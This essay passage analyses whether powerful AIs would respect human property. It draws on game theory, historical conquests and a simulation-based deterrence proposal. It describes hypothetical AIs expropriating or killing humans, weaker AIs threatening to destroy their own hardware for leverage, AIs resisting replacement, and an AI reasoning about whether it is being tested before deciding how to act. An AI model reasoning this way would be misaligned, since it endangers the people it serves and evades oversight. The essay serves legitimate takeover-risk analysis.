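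Taxes could have the same effect. If AIs took 2% of human property every year, people who earned nothing on it would have about 36% left after 50 years. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Humans with nothing to sell would lack that protection. The precedent argument would help them only if AIs saw a tax on humans as a threat to themselves.

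### Where the argument is strong and where it fails

The precedent argument gives an AI with a decisive advantage no reason for restraint, as Assadi accepts. He thinks such an AI is most likely to arise through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. Improvement accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once.

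Assadi thinks the record of recent AI research makes either answer about equally likely. But he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5–10%, because AIs would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and produce all their own training data. He told AXRP that the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery would be 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from the possibility of an AI that emerges suddenly and is self-sufficient. These figures are personal judgments, but they show that Assadi doesn't expect property rights to solve the problem of such an AI.

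Having several strong AIs would not guarantee safety either, because a single violation might end the rule against expropriation. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of robbing humans even if doing so was irrational. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery is about 63%. After that, the others would have less reason to hold back, since property would already be insecure. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other to prevent it. The precedent argument therefore holds only if AIs punish violations quickly and also prefer not to commit them.

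The argument is strongest if power is spread among many different AIs that cannot act as one, and if most of them see a real chance of becoming weak. It is also stronger if AIs have long shared a legal system with humans, because their own loans, contracts and companies would then depend on it. Assadi expects AIs to have time to develop these ties because their skills are uneven, so they will work alongside humans for a while before they can replace them. Faster AI progress would shorten that period.

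Whether human work loses its value before humans' share of all wealth becomes tiny may matter as much as any of these conditions. While human work is valuable, trade gives AIs a reason to leave people alone. Once humans own only a tiny share of wealth, even a slight fear among AIs that their own property would be taken next could protect human property. The danger may be greatest if human work loses its value while people still own a large part of the world.

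## What happens when one generation of AIs does not expect to be replaced?

According to the precedent argument, AIs would leave human property alone because each of them might be weak one day too. The most likely way for an AI to become weak is for someone to build a better one. The older AI would then have savings that it could not add to by working or defend by force, much like a human in an economy run by AIs. This prospect gives an AI a reason to want a rule that protects the obsolete, unless it expects to remain the best forever.

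On AXRP in February 2026, Assadi imagined three kinds of AI living alongside idle humans: A, the weakest, B in the middle, and C, the most capable. If the stronger AIs robbed humans for being useless, A would see that it could be next. Filan objected that A still does useful work, so the AIs could exclude only those who do nothing. Assadi replied that A will probably be useless one day too, while still owning what it has saved. A rule that excludes those who don't work would then hurt A, as it would hurt anyone who plans to retire.

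### If C is the last

Suppose that A surpasses humans, B later surpasses A, and C later surpasses B. Everyone knows that C is the last generation, because nobody will ever build anything better. Once C no longer needs B's work, it takes B's property, since no later AI will be strong enough to do the same to C. B foresees that it will lose everything to C whether or not it robs A, so it gains nothing by sparing A. A can work out that B will rob it, so it gains nothing by sparing humans. Humans would then lose their property to A, perhaps long before C existed.

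This is backward induction with generations in place of rounds. It works because C's treatment of B does not depend on how B behaved. Affonso found that some current models keep cooperating in a round they know is the last, so C, as the last generation, might spare B out of something like principle. But if C spares B whatever B has done, B can still rob A and humans without fear of retaliation from C. B has a reason for restraint only if C might rob it for robbing others but would otherwise leave it alone.

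### How players who retire can cooperate

Economists have studied a similar problem in organizations whose members all leave eventually. Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) argued that these members will cooperate more than a one-off model predicts if the organization itself has no end. Salant's *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players* (1991) and Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) extended the folk theorem to this setting. Kandori proved that players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough.

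*Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023) describes the standard overlapping-generations (OLG) model. In every round, n players play the same game. Each player stays for nT rounds, and every T rounds a newcomer replaces the oldest player.

In a simple example, two players at a time play a prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player lives for 20 rounds, spending the first ten with an older partner and the last ten with a younger one. Both cooperate in every round except the older player's last, when the older one betrays and the younger one still cooperates. If anyone breaks this rule, everyone betrays from then on.

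The older player gets 5 in its last round. If it betrayed one round earlier, it would get 5 and then 1, less than the 3 and then 5 it gets by waiting. The younger player gives up 1 in that round, but then earns 32 instead of 10 over ten rounds with a newcomer. Over a whole life, each player earns 59, compared with 20 if everyone always betrayed.

Nobody can make a player cooperate in its last round, but the prospect of betraying its younger partners without punishment in that round gives it a reason to cooperate until then. The younger players accept this loss because they expect the same chance at the end of their own lives. Cooperation can continue without any player living forever, as long as newcomers keep arriving.

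This arrangement fails if the players know which newcomer will be the last. The last newcomer will have no younger partner, so it has no reason to give up even 1 for the older player's pension. The older player expects this and betrays one round earlier, and the same logic leads both to betray in all ten of their rounds together. The older player's old age will then be worth the same whatever it does when young, so it refuses to give its own older partner a pension. The same reasoning applies to each earlier pair, back to the first.

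### If a successor is only likely

An even simpler model, which the economist Peter Hammond introduced in 1975, gives a threshold. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, tested the model with students. Each player moves once, choosing whether to support the previous player. A player gets 50 for both giving and receiving support, 30 for doing neither, 70 for only receiving, and 15 for only giving.

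Suppose each player supports its predecessor as long as every earlier player did the same. Let s be the chance that a successor will come, and assume that a player without a successor receives no support. Giving support is then worth 50s + 15(1 − s), and refusing is worth 30, so giving support is at least as good as refusing when s is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

So AIs would not have to be certain of being replaced, but the chance must stay above the threshold for every generation. If everyone knows that the tenth generation will put its chance of being replaced at 20%, the tenth will refuse support, and the first nine will then refuse too. The chance could fall that low if AI progress slowed as it approached a technical limit.

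Some cooperation can survive even when the chance of another round gradually falls towards zero. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) studied this case in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*. For an important class of games, they found exactly how fast the chance can fall before constant betrayal becomes the only possible outcome. Cooperation is easier to sustain when players can cooperate by degrees, because cheating on a small favor may gain very little. AIs near a technical limit might therefore tax obsolete AIs more heavily with each generation instead of taking everything from them at once.

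### What the successors would have to know

In Offerman and colleagues' experiment, each player had a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the last player got 40 whatever they chose. If everyone had obeyed the rule, giving support would have been the better choice. Yet only 5 of 31 choices were supportive. When the researchers recommended the rule to a second group and explained why it worked, 11 of 30 were.

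The students also wrote down complete strategies, which a computer then arranged in random order a million times. With the recommendation, support started at 37% but soon fell to 7%. Without it, support stayed at about 18%. Many students had adopted the recommended rule of refusing support forever after a single refusal, and 42% had decided to refuse whatever happened. One refusal then made everyone who followed the rule later refuse too. AIs that treated one robbery as the end of all property rights would have the same weakness.

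*Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel 2003) describes a more forgiving rule that punishes only the generation that misbehaved. Under such a rule, C would take B's property if B had robbed A without cause, and no later AI would hold this against C. But to know whether B was a robber or was itself punishing one, C must know what A did before that, and so on into the past. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar 1998) shows that even mild limits on what each generation knows make support break down unless players choose partly at random, and those random strategies also break down when the players' preferences change slightly.

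AIs could keep far better records than people do, but they could also edit them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) proves that players who choose which parts of their record to show will almost always betray in the prisoner's dilemma if they live long enough. A long-lived player has time to collect plenty of good reports and can hide the rest.

### Will progress ever stop?

On AXRP, Filan raised the possibility of a last generation of AIs. Designers might eventually use up every improvement that a given amount of matter allows, though he called this a very distant limit. Assadi agreed that it seemed far away, but said obsolescence might continue even then. Much of the past century's economic growth came from social inventions, such as better ways to run large companies. Tastes also change, so the AIs that are best at making one kind of children's bracelet might lose their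 work when another comes into fashion.

This reply is partly persuasive, because fashion has no natural last step. But an AI that falls out of fashion could lose its customers without losing its power. It could still own chips and weapons, and a very capable one could learn to make the new bracelet. Changing tastes would give C a reason to protect obsolete AIs only if going out of fashion would also leave C unable to defend itself.

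Filan made a better argument for Assadi's position when they discussed leaps in the ability to coordinate. It would be a strange coincidence if exactly one such leap remained, so AIs that had just made one should expect another. That might reassure humans for a long time. Filan added that the leaps would still end eventually, and that Assadi would then need a different argument.

How much doubt about being the last generation would deter robbery depends on how much the robber and its victims own. Suppose a generation can use what it steals at once, but loses all its own property if a later generation punishes it. The robber then expects to gain unless the chance of that punishment is greater than the victims' wealth divided by the robber's own.

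| Robbery | Robber's share of wealth | Victims' share | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B robs humans | 99% | 1% | about 1% |
| C robs everyone else, early on | 30% | 70% | no chance is enough |
| C robs everyone else, later | 60% | 40% | about 67% |
| C robs everyone else, much later | 95% | 5% | about 5% |

If B thinks there is even a 2% chance that C will judge it by its conduct, B should leave humans alone. A little doubt can therefore stop the regress from reaching back to the first AIs. The same doubt restrains C much less, because C's most tempting victim is B. If C decides to rob B, it already risks everything, so it has no further reason to spare humans. Humans might be safe under several generations of AIs and then lose their property to the last one.

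### A strike by weaker AIs

Assadi's next argument applies even if nothing replaces C. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, weaker AIs might refuse to work for the strongest, or at least demand more pay. Filan imagined an economy in which the strongest AIs were 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs 40% and humans 0%. To rob humans, the strongest AIs might have to fight the weaker ones too.

For example, suppose the weaker AIs produce 40 a year and keep 30 as wages. If robbing humans brought the strongest AIs an extra 2 a year but made the weaker AIs demand 10% higher wages, the strongest would pay 3 more in wages and lose 1 a year overall. The weaker AIs wouldn't need to organize a strike for this to happen, because each worker that fears robbery has its own reasons to save less, hide its wealth and ask for more money.

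Filan replied that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the dead AIs' computers. This would make conquest more tempting for AIs than it is for people, since Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that expected an attack might blow up their own data center and leave nothing to steal.

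They disagreed about whether this threat would work. Filan thought owners would protect very valuable computers better. Assadi said people have put less effort into protecting each computer as computers have become cheaper, and that he had often dropped his own. Filan also doubted that an AI could destroy itself as easily as a person can. Assadi thought millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to learn how, because it would help them bargain. They left it as an open empirical question.

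The threat would have to be very effective. In the example, the strongest AIs gain 10 a year from dealing with the weaker ones. If copies of the strongest AIs could produce 60 a year on the same machines, the strongest AIs would gain more by seizing the machines unless the weaker AIs destroyed more than five-sixths of them. A war would bring other losses, but a strike alone would offer little protection against an AI that could quickly replace the strikers.

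### Small models that stay useful

Assadi also suggested that small models may always suit some work, because simple, repetitive tasks don't need a large one. If the strongest AIs killed the existing small models and took their property, they would then have to build more. Filan pointed out that a large model is often the better choice because it finishes sooner, but he accepted that tiny models are best for some jobs.

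If this is right, C will always need small models, but they don't have to own property. C could build new ones that work without wages, and after one robbery it would have both the stolen wealth and a cheaper workforce.

Small models that were sure of always being useful would also have little reason to defend humans, because Filan's line between those who work and those who don't would leave them on the safe side. They would fear a robbery of humans, and so protect humans, only if each of them thought that C might replace it with another small model.

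### Retirement and upgrades

Assadi also suggested, calling the idea even more speculative, that AIs might want to work for a while and then retire to enjoy their wealth. This may answer the regress better. Filan replied that people retire because they grow old, and that anyone building an AI to work would prefer that it not want to retire. Assadi answered that the prospect of retirement makes some people, such as startup founders, work harder, but he did not want to rest his case on it.

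Retirement could matter because the overlapping-generations models require newcomers, who do not have to be any better than the players they replace. If AIs of type C kept retiring and handing their work to new AIs of the same type, technical progress could stop completely without there ever being a last generation. Retired AIs would need protection from working ones, but the working AIs would not have to extend it to humans, and a retired AI that kept its weapons would not need it at all.

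Assadi asked why humans couldn't avoid becoming obsolete through constant upgrades if AIs could. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it and inspect their training data and artificial neurons, while evolution did not build the brain for updates. Assadi replied that a digital copy of a human mind should have many of the same advantages. Upgrades might make some people useful partners again, but they would not help people who remained as they are now. An AI that had already taken control could also refuse to allow upgrades.

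### Partners of its own making

An AI with a decisive advantage could decide whether there would be a next generation. It could forbid others to build better AIs and improve itself instead. But it might want help with projects too far away to control closely. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so machines there would have to make many decisions for themselves.

Distant copies of an AI might not keep its goals. Assadi expects their values to drift over many generations of copying, because neither a brain nor an AI stores its values in a separate file. If each of 1,000 copies had a 1% chance per century of coming to oppose the original AI, about ten would do so in the first century. Some might become strong enough to be peer AIs, and the original would again have to consider how others would respond to it.

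It is much less clear that an AI's copies would care what the original had done to humans. A copy with the original's memories would know why the original had robbed humans, and would probably have done the same. A copy that feared for its own property could accept a rule that only prohibited robbing other copies.

The original AI would also choose what its successors wanted and what they knew about the past. Rangel shows that selfish generations invest nothing in later ones unless they get something back, such as support in old age. A selfish AI would likewise build a powerful successor only if the successor shared its goals or would reliably leave its property alone. It would be unlikely to build one that might punish it for robbing humans. If it robbed them before building any successors, only the expected opinion of minds it had not yet designed could deter it.

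An AI that expected to lose control of its successors could still protect itself, at little loss, by sparing humans. Assadi notes that bargains can fail when the parties cannot bind their future selves, and a successor's promise to protect its maker would have this weakness. A long-standing custom that newer minds spare older ones might be more reliable, and humans would be the obvious first case. If humans owned only a tiny share of all wealth, the AI would gain little by taking it, so even a slight added risk of ruin from breaking the custom would be reason enough to keep it. But the AI could also avoid the risk by never building a successor strong enough to rob it.

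## What have powerful groups done once the weaker side could not retaliate?

People have often been strong enough to rob other people, and both sides in the dispute over AI cite such cases because no AI has ever been strong enough to rob humanity. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans saw themselves as being on the last round of the game. Assadi thinks that people exaggerate how much conquerors usually take and that taking everything has rarely served a conqueror's interests.

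To judge between them, we can ask whether the stronger side in each case took everything, whether anyone else punished it, and whether it went on to rob other groups. If nobody punished it, reputation did little to protect the victims. If it went on to rob others, onlookers had good reason to fear being next.

### Cherokee removal

Early American governments usually bought land from Native nations because fighting for it would have cost more. According to Plains Humanities, a website about the Great Plains, the population balance shifted toward European Americans after 1812, and Native people rarely had any choice but to sell after that. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) links the treaties' terms to this kind of shift. Spirling compared the wording of agreements made between 1784 and 1911 and found that it grew harsher over the nineteenth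 century. The last round therefore arrived gradually, with American offers getting worse as Native nations lost the ability to retaliate.

The Cherokees of Georgia and neighboring states had adopted much of what American officials urged on them. They wrote a constitution in 1827, and *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) shows that most of their households produced surplus food. Congress still passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws against Cherokee self-government were unconstitutional, but President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling. A minority of Cherokees signed a removal treaty in 1835, and in 1838 the army began rounding up 19,000 people to send to what is now Oklahoma. According to *Trails of Tears, Plural* (2024), in the magazine Humanities, between 4,000 and 5,000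 of them died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards. *The price of Cherokee removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) puts the deaths considerably below 4,000.

Assadi thinks removal was a mistake even in terms of American self-interest. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Assadi thinks Jackson abandoned this policy out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers off Cherokee land. He argues that other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously, and that the Indian Wars became worse.

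Indian removal was expensive. According to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of a book by the historian Claudio Saunt, the government budgeted $500,000 for the whole policy and spent about $75 million. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore roughly 44% of the total social costs of removing the Cherokees. But the Cherokees' largest loss was land they were never paid for, and that land made other people richer. Removal could therefore lose money for taxpayers while greatly benefiting the Georgians who pushed for it. Similarly, a few AIs might rob humans if other AIs would bear most of the burden.

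Jefferson and Jackson differed less than Assadi suggests. Jefferson declared in 1803 that the eastern nations could move to the newly bought Louisiana territory in exchange for their land, and Jackson called removal the "happy consummation" of a policy almost thirty years old, as Humanities points out. Even Jefferson's farming plan would have left the tribes little land. Assadi told AXRP that the tribes might have needed only a tenth of their land and would have given up the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". He considers the plan economically rational but does not claim it was just. An AI that followed Jefferson's example would take most of what humans own, and might still leave them better off if it taught them to use the rest much better.

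If the tribes did become more distrustful, they had little power to punish the United States for it. The government kept signing treaties with them until Congress ended the practice in 1871. The Osages refused for more than a decade to leave their villages in Oklahoma, but gave way once the Cherokees arrived. When the Sauk leader Black Hawk resisted removal in 1832, American forces killed about 260 people at the Bad Axe River, many of them as they tried to escape across the Mississippi.

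In the 1830s and 1840s, the United States forced about 88,000 people from northern and southern Native nations to move west of the Mississippi, and between 12,000 and 17,000 of them died. The Sauks and their allies the Mesquakies had to move four times, and their numbers fell from 6,500 in 1830 to 1,280 in 1860. The government also took land from nations already living in the west to make room for the newcomers.

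For most of a century, white Americans expropriated others while their own property stayed secure. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840 that love of property was keener in the United States than in any other country. The other Native nations were right to fear being next, but they could not stop removal, and the voters who could have stopped it had nothing to fear from it. This is a serious problem for the precedent argument, which depends on the powerful seeing themselves as possible victims.

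### Conquerors who left people some of their property

Assadi told AXRP that after the Spanish conquest of Mexico, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because it was easier to govern through people whom everyone already obeyed. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought on the Spanish side, kept some of its lands. He also describes how Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture.

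In these cases, a small number of conquerors wanted to rule many people, so they needed local officials and farmers who could pay taxes. Filan objected that conquerors such as the Romans often enslaved people even when they didn't take everything. Assadi replied that this was not typical even of the Romans, who had not enslaved everybody in Gaul or taken most of the land there. But that is a low standard for treatment of the conquered. The royal family's titles did not help most people in Mexico, where the Spanish demanded forced labor and epidemics killed most of the native population within a century.

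After the East India Company gained power in Bengal, it could break its promises to any one ruler, but for some years it still needed somebody in the post. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded the army, become ruler of Bengal. He took the throne in 1757, and not long afterwards the Company effectively ruled Bengal itself. It replaced him in 1760 but brought him back three years later, when his successor turned against it.

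Other Indian princes did better. Assadi notes that the British never confiscated all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The British had taken over several princely states before the rebellion of 1857, and afterwards promised to leave the rest alone. So the princes were safe partly because Indians had shown they could retaliate, and partly because the princes were useful in preventing another revolt. Hyderabad's royal family lost its position to independent India, which had no need to keep Britain's promises. If humans relied on one generation of AIs to protect their property, the next generation might likewise have no need to keep its predecessors' promises.

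Tasmania comes closest to the conquest that people worried about AI have in mind. When Europeans arrived, rising seas had cut its people off from Australia for about 12,000 years. They had lost many technologies by then, though researchers dispute how many. Settlers killed many of them in scattered fighting. The colonial authorities then moved the few survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Their descendants today trace their ancestry mainly to Tasmanian women who lived with seal hunters on other islands.

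Assadi calls this the most plausible case he knows of in which it was clearly in the conquerors' interest to take everything. He attributes it to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system and the lack of any Tasmanian authority the settlers could have negotiated with. The last reason explains the lack of a treaty better than it explains the outcome, since the colony could have kept settlers off some of the hunting grounds without anyone's agreement. The settlers wanted the land, and they could use it without the people who lived there.

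Whether something is worth taking may matter more than the gap in technology, which only affects whether a conqueror can take it. Assadi expects conquerors to take more when the gap is larger, but the Cherokees had courts, farms and treaties and still lost their homeland. In Michigan, where settlers had less use for the land, only about 650 of some 8,000 Native people moved west.

### Confiscation between people under the same law

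Assadi argues that the worst expropriations often happened when groups without a common legal system met in war, so AIs that had grown up under human law should behave better. Medieval kings are a hard test for this claim because they often robbed their own subjects. In *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, Veitch (1986) tried to explain when these robberies happened without assuming that the kings or their victims were irrational.

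The English crown's treatment of the Jews is the clearest example. The Church forbade Christians to charge interest, and English kings barred Jews from most other business with Christians, so Jews became the country's main moneylenders. The kings protected them and helped them collect what they were owed in return for payments to the crown. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, cites an estimate that these payments came to about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, or a seventh of the crown's revenue, though the historian Robert Stacey told him the true share was lower.

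Veitch argued that a king gains by delaying default while he expects to borrow more than he pays in interest. Barzel replies that no lender could survive for long on those terms. He thinks lenders were safe because taxing them brought the king more than robbing them would.

Suppose the lenders have £10,000 out on loan and the king could earn 10% a year by using the money himself. Seizing it is then worth £1,000 a year to him. He gains more by protecting the lenders if he can collect £1,500 a year from them in taxes, but more by seizing everything if rival lenders arrive and the taxes fall to £500.

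England's kings seem to have turned on Jewish lenders as Italian lenders became available to replace them. The Italians began to do business in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of all the Jews' movable property, and over the next twenty years his taxes ruined them. Edward I expelled the community in 1290. Barzel suggests that the kings moved slowly because they could get more by letting the Jewish lenders keep working while replacements became available. An AI that still needed human workers might behave well for the same reason.

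Barzel admits that he cannot say why the Italians did not expect the same treatment. Veitch's figures suggest that the reason was that a king who robbed the Italians would have put much more at risk. A rough estimate puts Jewish wealth in England at no more than £6,000 in 1274, while Italian merchants bought over £23,000 worth of English wool in a typical year.

The last step fits Barzel's theory less well. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama, 2010) cites research showing that Edward did not profit directly from the expulsion. Koyama also explains that a ruler strong enough to keep order is strong enough to rob people, so his promises mean little unless others can hold him to them. Medieval kings depended on lords who had their own soldiers, and guilds of foreign merchants could organize a boycott if a ruler robbed one of their members. England's 3,000 to 5,000 Jews had no army and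 no such guild.

Some other groups also became less safe, as kings robbed lenders who were not Jewish. In 1294 Edward I seized the property of the Riccardi of Lucca, an Italian company that had been his bankers for over twenty years. In France, Philip IV expelled the Jews in 1306. The next year he arrested the Templars, a Christian military order that had also become a major lender, and took their property.

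These cases support the precedent argument better than anything in American history, because the later victims did not belong to the same group as the first. They had in common only that the king wanted their money. But the lords, England's most powerful property owners, became more secure when the weakest lost everything in the expulsion of 1290. According to Koyama, the negotiations that accompanied the expulsion strengthened parliament and helped lay the foundations of constitutional government.

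A shared law could even make robbery easier. From the 1190s, Jewish lenders in England had to keep records of their loans in official chests. The records helped them prove what they were owed, but also showed the king how much he could take.

### War Communism

Assadi's best evidence that expropriation hurts those who carry it out comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. Lenin predicted that within six months their state would be the greatest in the world. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output instead fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin soon backed down and allowed private trade again.

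Expropriation can explain only part of this collapse. Russia had just lost a world war and was fighting a civil war, which would have emptied cities and closed factories under any policy. Still, taking peasants' grain gave them an obvious reason to grow less of it, and Lenin's retreat suggests he came to see the policy as a failure.

Several foreign governments also punished the Bolsheviks by refusing for years to recognize the new state or lend to it, partly because it had seized their citizens' property and refused to repay the old government's debts. The United States faced nothing similar after Cherokee removal, which had cost foreign investors nothing.

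War Communism was disastrous because it threatened almost everyone who produced anything. It is therefore a good argument against abolishing property in general, but a much weaker one against taking property from a group that produces nothing. The AIs in Assadi's scenario would resemble the Bolsheviks if robbing humans made all AIs afraid to work or invest, but they would be more like Jackson's voters if they were sure that only humans were in danger.

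### What the stronger side still wanted

The cases differ most in what the stronger side wanted from the people it had beaten.

| Weaker side | What the stronger side wanted from it | What the stronger side took | Who else lost property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees | Land | Nearly all their land in the southeast | Other Native nations, but not settlers |
| Tasmanians | Land | Practically everything | Aboriginal peoples on the mainland, but not settlers |
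| Aztecs and their neighbors | Labor, taxes and local rulers | Power and much land, though some nobles and allies kept theirs | Other peoples of the Americas |
| Bengal | Taxes and, for a time, a local ruler | Power and tax revenue | Other Indian states |
| Indian princes after 1857 | Help in governing | Independence, but often not land | Nobody comparable |
| English Jews | Loans and taxes, until others could lend | Everything, over about fifty years | Some Italian bankers |
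| Russian owners and peasants | Factories and food | Factories and much of the harvest | Almost everyone |

Conquerors usually left more to people whose work, taxes or cooperation they wanted. When they wanted only the land, they took nearly all of it. The Bolsheviks are the main exception, and they seem to have misjudged their own interests. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and famous ones may be unrepresentative, because historians have little to record when a strong group leaves a weak one alone.

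None of the conquerors had reached a final round with everybody. Medieval kings still needed their lords, and the Spanish and the British had rivals in Europe. L, the loss that others could impose on the conqueror in each later round, was close to zero when counting only certain victims, but never when counting the whole world. We can therefore learn a good deal from history about how the powerful treated groups they had no reason to fear, but very little about how a ruler would act if nobody else could affect it.

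Moral restraint also played a part. The House of Representatives passed the Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97, so three changed votes would have defeated it. According to Humanities, many opponents thought it would damage the honor of a Christian nation, though some simply disliked Jackson. Even if the bill had failed, Jackson and Georgia would have kept pushing for removal. AIs that were indifferent to humans would have no such moral concern, so a vote among them might not be close.

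### How an AI's position would differ

Some differences between AIs and past conquerors would favor the weak. The American government could legally use soldiers against settlers who occupied Native land, but it rarely did. AIs might control their own members better. They might also predict the cost of a robbery more accurately than that government, which spent 150 times what it had budgeted. Assadi told AXRP that Jackson seems to have hated American Indians after fighting them in Florida, whereas an indifferent AI would have no grudge. Settlers in Georgia wanted the particular fields that the Cherokees were farming, but AIs could expand into deserts or space and might have little use for the places where people live.

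Koyama notes that a king's wish for a trustworthy reputation only partly restrains him, because no dynasty rules forever. An AI that expected to last millions of years would have more reason to take a steady income from people rather than seize their wealth once, provided they had something to give it.

Conquerors have sometimes spared people they needed, but an advanced AI might not need people at all. The Mongols spared Chinese farmers because they wanted taxes, and the Spanish kept Aztec nobles because they had too few officials of their own. An AI could build machines to do the farmers' work and run copies of itself to do the officials' work. The people it conquered would then be like the Tasmanians, who were useless to the new arrivals and lived on resources the arrivals could use.

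The victims in most of these cases could also hope for help from outsiders. Native nations played Britain, France and the United States against one another, and their position worsened as Britain and France left. Humans could do the same with peer AIs that had different goals, but not with AIs that had agreed to divide the world among themselves.

The most favorable precedent for humans is probably the Indian princes, who kept their lands for ninety years after 1857 under a much stronger power. The British left them alone because the princes were useful and because attacking them might have started another rebellion. Humans would have neither protection once AIs could do all human work and easily put down a revolt. Their safety would then depend on whether the AIs saw human property as part of the same system as their own, as American settlers never did with Cherokee property.

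## Could an AI be confident that nobody is watching?

An AI that had defeated every rival it knew of might still suspect that an observer it did not know of was watching. As long as it did, it could not rule out a later reward or punishment, so it could not be entirely sure that it had reached a final round.

Even if the AI ruled out spies and hidden rivals, it might still suspect that its whole world, including the humans it has just defeated, is a simulation that somebody is running to see what it will do.

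### Why a winner might suspect a test

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument assumes that an advanced civilization could simulate its ancestors in enough detail to give the simulated people experiences like ours. He argued that at least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilizations at our stage survive long enough to run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

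If one civilization in a thousand survives and each survivor runs a million simulations of its past, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. Someone who cannot tell simulated histories from real ones, and who thinks each history is equally likely to be their own, should then put the chance of living in a real one at about 0.1%.

An AI has more reason than a person to suspect that it is being watched. Developers test AIs in artificial settings before releasing them, so an AI would know that situations like its own are often tests. Testers would most like to see what it does when it could seize power. Mental Maths Mentor (2026) argues in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy* that any civilization able to build a superintelligent AI would run many such simulations before releasing a real one.

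But suspicion alone gives the AI no reason to spare anyone. It also needs some idea of what the people running the simulation want.

### An offer from people who have not been born yet

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way to give an AI reason to doubt that nobody is watching. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* makes a similar argument directly to future AIs.

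The plan is for a future in which humanity has built a superintelligent AI that shares its values and people have spread over a large part of the universe. They then use a small fraction of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to improve itself much. If computer simulations could not do this, people could use real planets with false skies.

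In some of these worlds an AI that is indifferent to humans takes over, and the people outside watch what it does. To pass their test, it must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave the simulated humans unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the people outside reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

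The AI must rewrite itself so that it can't turn on the people of Earth, and it must do so before it becomes much smarter or tries to find out whether its world is real. Without this rule the test would be useless, because a real AI could treat humans well while it was in doubt, establish after a few centuries that nobody was watching, and then kill them. The simulators therefore reward only AIs that bind themselves while they are still unsure. An AI that has done so can later colonize the galaxy and become certain that its world is real, but it will still be unable to turn on the people of Earth.

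AIs in the real world will never receive the ten planets, but the offer still works on them because they cannot rule out that they are in one of the tests. They are in a similar position to the people in Delton and colleagues' argument who treat strangers well in case they meet again.

### How small a chance would be enough?

Let p be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation whose makers reward sparing humans, and p′ the chance that its makers reward the opposite. Let r be the reward and c the cost of sparing humans, both as shares of what the AI would own if its world were real. Sparing them brings an expected reward of p·r and costs c. Killing them brings p′·r. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should therefore spare humans if

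(p − p′) · r > c.

*Alignment by default* takes its figure for c from Yudkowsky, who calculated that an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. If r is 1%, p − p′ must then exceed 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.01, or about 5 in 100 million.

Sparing humans may have larger drawbacks for the AI than lost sunlight. An AI that kept Earth habitable could not turn the whole planet into a spacecraft factory, so it might start expanding a little later. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. If other civilizations are also expanding, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. Sparing humans might also make the AI slightly more likely to lose the war.

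| What sparing humans costs the AI | c | r | p − p′ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 in 10 billion | 1% | about 5 in 100 million |
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | about 1 in 2,200 |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | 1% | 2 in 100 million |
| A year's delay, with others expanding | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1 in a million |
| A 0.1-point lower chance of winning | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
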